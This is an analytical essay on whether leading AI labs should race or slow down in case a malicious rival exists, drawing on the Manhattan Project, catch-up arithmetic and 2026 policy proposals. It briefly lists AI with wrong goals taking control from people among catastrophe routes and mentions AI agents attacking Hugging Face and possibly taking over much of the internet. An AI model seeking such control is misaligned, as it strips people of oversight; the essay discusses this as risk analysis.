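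This reason for restraint doesn't apply against a rival that never stops. In the example, racing against such a rival is always better than giving up, because the disaster may happen anyway and a developer that races has a chance of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if an opponent is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that each side can influence what the other does. Their answer is convincing for governments and companies that watch each other, but less so for a secretive lab that doesn't care what anyone else does.

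### Does a worse developer exist, and would it keep going?

There is no public evidence of a malicious lab near the frontier. One could exist unnoticed, but a developer that refuses to slow down for fear of one is acting on a possibility. If an ordinary rival took the lead, much less would be lost than if a malicious lab did.

A lab that wanted destruction for its own sake would presumably keep going even if the leaders slowed down. The mining heir's incentives are more mixed, because he needs a system that obeys him. If the leaders slowed down, he could use some of the extra time to make his system safer for himself. A slower race might then give him a better chance of ruling with a system he controls.

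#### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, America's secret programme to build an atomic bomb, shows how badly people can misjudge a rival. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the project's scientists were refugees who feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

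Germany had a nuclear programme, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, was a leading figure in it. But the German army gave up control of the programme in 1942, after concluding that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Allies didn't know how little progress the Germans had made until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

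Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build a bomb, but the American work continued. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and America tested the first bomb in July.

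The Allies did have a worse rival in Nazi Germany, and a German victory in the race would have been terrible, but the German bomb project had already slowed down and was in no position to take the lead. The Allies took more than two years to establish this, even though their intelligence services were looking for the project. A developer today could race just as hard against a malicious lab that had given up or never existed.

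The Allies' fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Germany had the physicists, the uranium and an early start, and outsiders could not be sure what it was doing. Even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was a strong reason to begin their own project. It was a much weaker reason to continue after papers captured at Strasbourg in late 1944 indicated that Germany was not close to a bomb, but by then the project had other purposes. A lab that says it is racing to stop someone worse should be able to say what evidence would make it slow down.

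The project also helped the next country build a bomb. Days after the attack on Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how scientists had made the bomb. The Soviet Union, which also had spies inside the project, tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949.

### How long would a lead survive?

Simple arithmetic, which comes from no published model, shows how much a slowdown could cost. Suppose a follower is G months behind. The leader slows to a pace of v, measured in months of progress at the frontier's former speed per calendar month, while the follower moves at a pace of u. The follower catches up after

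G / (u − v) months

or never, if u is no higher than v.

| Follower's pace (u) | Leader stops (v = 0), 4 months ahead | Leader at half speed (v = 0.5), 4 months ahead | Leader at half speed, 8 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.4 | 10 months | Never | Never |

Leads of four and eight months roughly match how far followers have usually trailed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei estimates American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A newcomer that had just bought its chips would be much further behind.

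Finishing first matters more to a malicious lab than catching up. Suppose the leading developers are 12 months from AGI, then halve their speed. They would need 24 months, a year longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make models behave as intended. But a malicious lab four months behind would need only 16 months at the old speed, so it would finish eight months before the leaders if it didn't slow down. It would finish after them only if its pace were below two-thirds (16/24) of the old speed.

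#### Why the follower would slow down too

If the leading lab slows down, a follower probably can't maintain its earlier speed. As it catches up, it has less left to copy, so its pace falls towards what its own research can support. thezvi thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if Chinese labs had to push the frontier forward themselves.

Gan assumes that progress rises with the square root of research compute, which allows a rough estimate of the effect. At the same level of capability, a lab with a tenth of the leader's former research compute would progress at √0.1, or about 0.32, of the leader's former speed. It could get close to a leader that had slowed to half speed, but not pass it.

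To maintain two-thirds of the old speed on its own, the malicious lab would need about 44% of the compute that a leading lab would have used for research. Owning that much compute would have cost around $7 billion in 2026, and more each year after that. So the third premise looks false for a typical newcomer, but it could be true for a very rich lab with experienced researchers.

A slowdown might also help such a lab. If the leaders ordered fewer chips, the lab could rent chips for less. Some researchers who disliked the slower pace might join it. Nobody has measured how much these effects would speed it up.

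The leaders could also speed up again. If the leader works at half speed and the follower at full speed, a four-month lead shrinks by only half a month each month, which leaves time to respond to a visible rival. But the leaders would have no warning about a lab that released nothing.

A lab that wants to kill a great many people doesn't have to finish first, so when it finishes matters more than how far ahead the leaders are. If the leaders kept their old speed, the lab would finish in month 16. If they slowed to half speed and the lab couldn't pass them without copying their work, it would finish after month 24. The leaders would have at least eight more months to prepare defences, though their head start over the lab might be shorter.

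### Would its victory be worse than racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument and then list what racing could cause. They call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they describe five ways it could happen:

- AI with the wrong goals takes control from people;
- a group that controls AGI uses it to dominate the world;
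- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses;
- people hand over power to AI little by little.

A malicious lab's victory is only one of the five. The others rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to dismiss the rest.

Slowing down is safer than racing only if it reduces the danger from accidents by more than it increases the danger from a malicious lab. Suppose, for illustration, that racing carries a 20% chance of an accidental disaster, that slowing down reduces this to 15%, and that a malicious lab winning would always be a disaster. If the malicious lab has a 0.5% chance of winning when others race, the total risk from racing is about 20.4%. Slowing down is then safer unless it raises the malicious lab's chance of winning above about 6%. If slowing down reduces the accident risk only to 19%,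 that threshold falls to about 1.7%.

Much therefore depends on how well the leaders use the time. Supporters of racing argue that safety research needs capable models to study, so slowing AI also slows safety research. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when studying AI's dangers on that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers would still have plenty to study during a slowdown that began now. A slowdown would also delay medical and other benefits, and the calculation leaves out this delay.

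### The case for keeping a lead

Aschenbrenner agrees that safety may require slowing down, but wants democracies to be far ahead first. A leader might need to wait six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. If it started two years ahead of a rival moving at full speed, it would still be 18 months ahead afterwards, but if it started only two months ahead, it would end up four months behind. Aschenbrenner says being able to "cash in" parts of a lead is perhaps the most important benefit of having one, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him.

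He also expects treaties to be unstable. Governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate will understand that a few months' lag could be permanent, so each will be tempted to break the agreement. He wants America to use its lead as it did with nuclear technology, when it helped other countries with peaceful uses in return for restraint on weapons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gives this some support in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more freedom to hold talks.

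A leader can keep its advantage by slowing its followers instead of speeding up. Export controls, better security and limits on distillation all do this, which is a good reason to think that careful developers could slow down somewhat without losing to China. But export controls wouldn't affect a malicious lab in Texas, and security against theft wouldn't slow a lab that isn't stealing.

Building a larger lead by going faster is harder to defend. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a leader that speeds up loses some of the time it hoped to gain. The leader must also choose to use its lead when its models are most profitable, without knowing exactly when the danger begins. If the people who control the leading company have turned malicious, a larger lead makes them more dangerous.

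### Who has to slow down

The number of labs that slow down makes a large difference. The table again assumes that AGI is 12 months away at the old speed and that the malicious lab is four months behind.

| Who slows to half speed | First leading lab finishes | Malicious lab finishes |
|---|---|---|
| One leading lab | Month 12 | Month 16 at the old speed |
| All the leading labs | Month 24 | Month 16 at the old speed, month 40 at a pace of 0.4 |
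| Every lab, under a rule with checks on compute | Month 24 | Month 32 if it obeys, about month 51 if it hides a tenth of a leader's research compute |

When one lab slows down alone, a malicious newcomer gains very little because the other leaders are still ahead of it. The slower lab may lose its place to a less careful competitor. Google, for instance, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next pre-training run. The slowdown would matter more if malicious people controlled one of the other leading labs.

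A rich malicious lab has its best opportunity when all the leading labs slow down and it doesn't. Companies also need legal permission to coordinate. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says Amodei wants governments to offer limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety.

A rule with checks on compute would also restrain the malicious lab. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications available. Verification is central to their plan because the two governments don't trust each other. A lab needing 1.5 gigawatts of power would find the checks very hard to escape. But a fixed limit on compute would become less effective as algorithms became more efficient,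 which is a good reason to restrict research as well as training.

Such a rule would also give its enforcers a lot of power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's proposals include no way to keep regulators honest, and that rules for frontier labs would let established companies shut out competitors. A corrupt official who could stop every lab except one might let that lab win. Independent inspectors and courts would reduce this danger, but stopping a lab that really was malicious would then take longer.

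### What the proposals of 2026 had achieved by December

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let in outside evaluators, companies in democracies would then coordinate on standards and pace, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. The essay links to a nonbinding public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

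By December the evaluators had started work at Anthropic, though with less access than the company had promised. The leading companies had not announced a common limit on their pace.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it had not produced one either. AP describes the accord as voluntary, with provisions for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Two months later OpenAI said it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This suggests the accord had done little to reassure the companies about each other.

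On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders called for binding or shared limits. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes Amodei's five principles for a federal law. Under them, developers would have to assess the risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally, and officials could stop either activity. These powers could cover a malicious lab that never released anything.

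Amodei's law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor. Suppose a lab produces such a model every six months and a 90-day wait stops all its work on capabilities. Its pace would fall by a third, and a follower four months behind would need a year to catch up. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the lab could keep working with its older models.

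Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, with a limit that could rise as safety methods improved (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). Developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of ability. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its post, which Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes, says shared standards are essential so that more cautious developers aren't at a "competitive disadvantage". OpenAI seems to be thinking mainly of its ordinary rivals, since a malicious lab could ignore a voluntary standard.

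None of this was law by December. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies had also kept releasing frontier models, and that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Some Democrats want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The United States and China have made some progress on AI cooperation, but not on slowing AI development. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes. The channel could help if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing had to decide whether Washington had ordered it. It will work well only if the governments agree on what counts as an incident and who responds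 to reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chan had told reporters before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and little at the meeting suggested otherwise.
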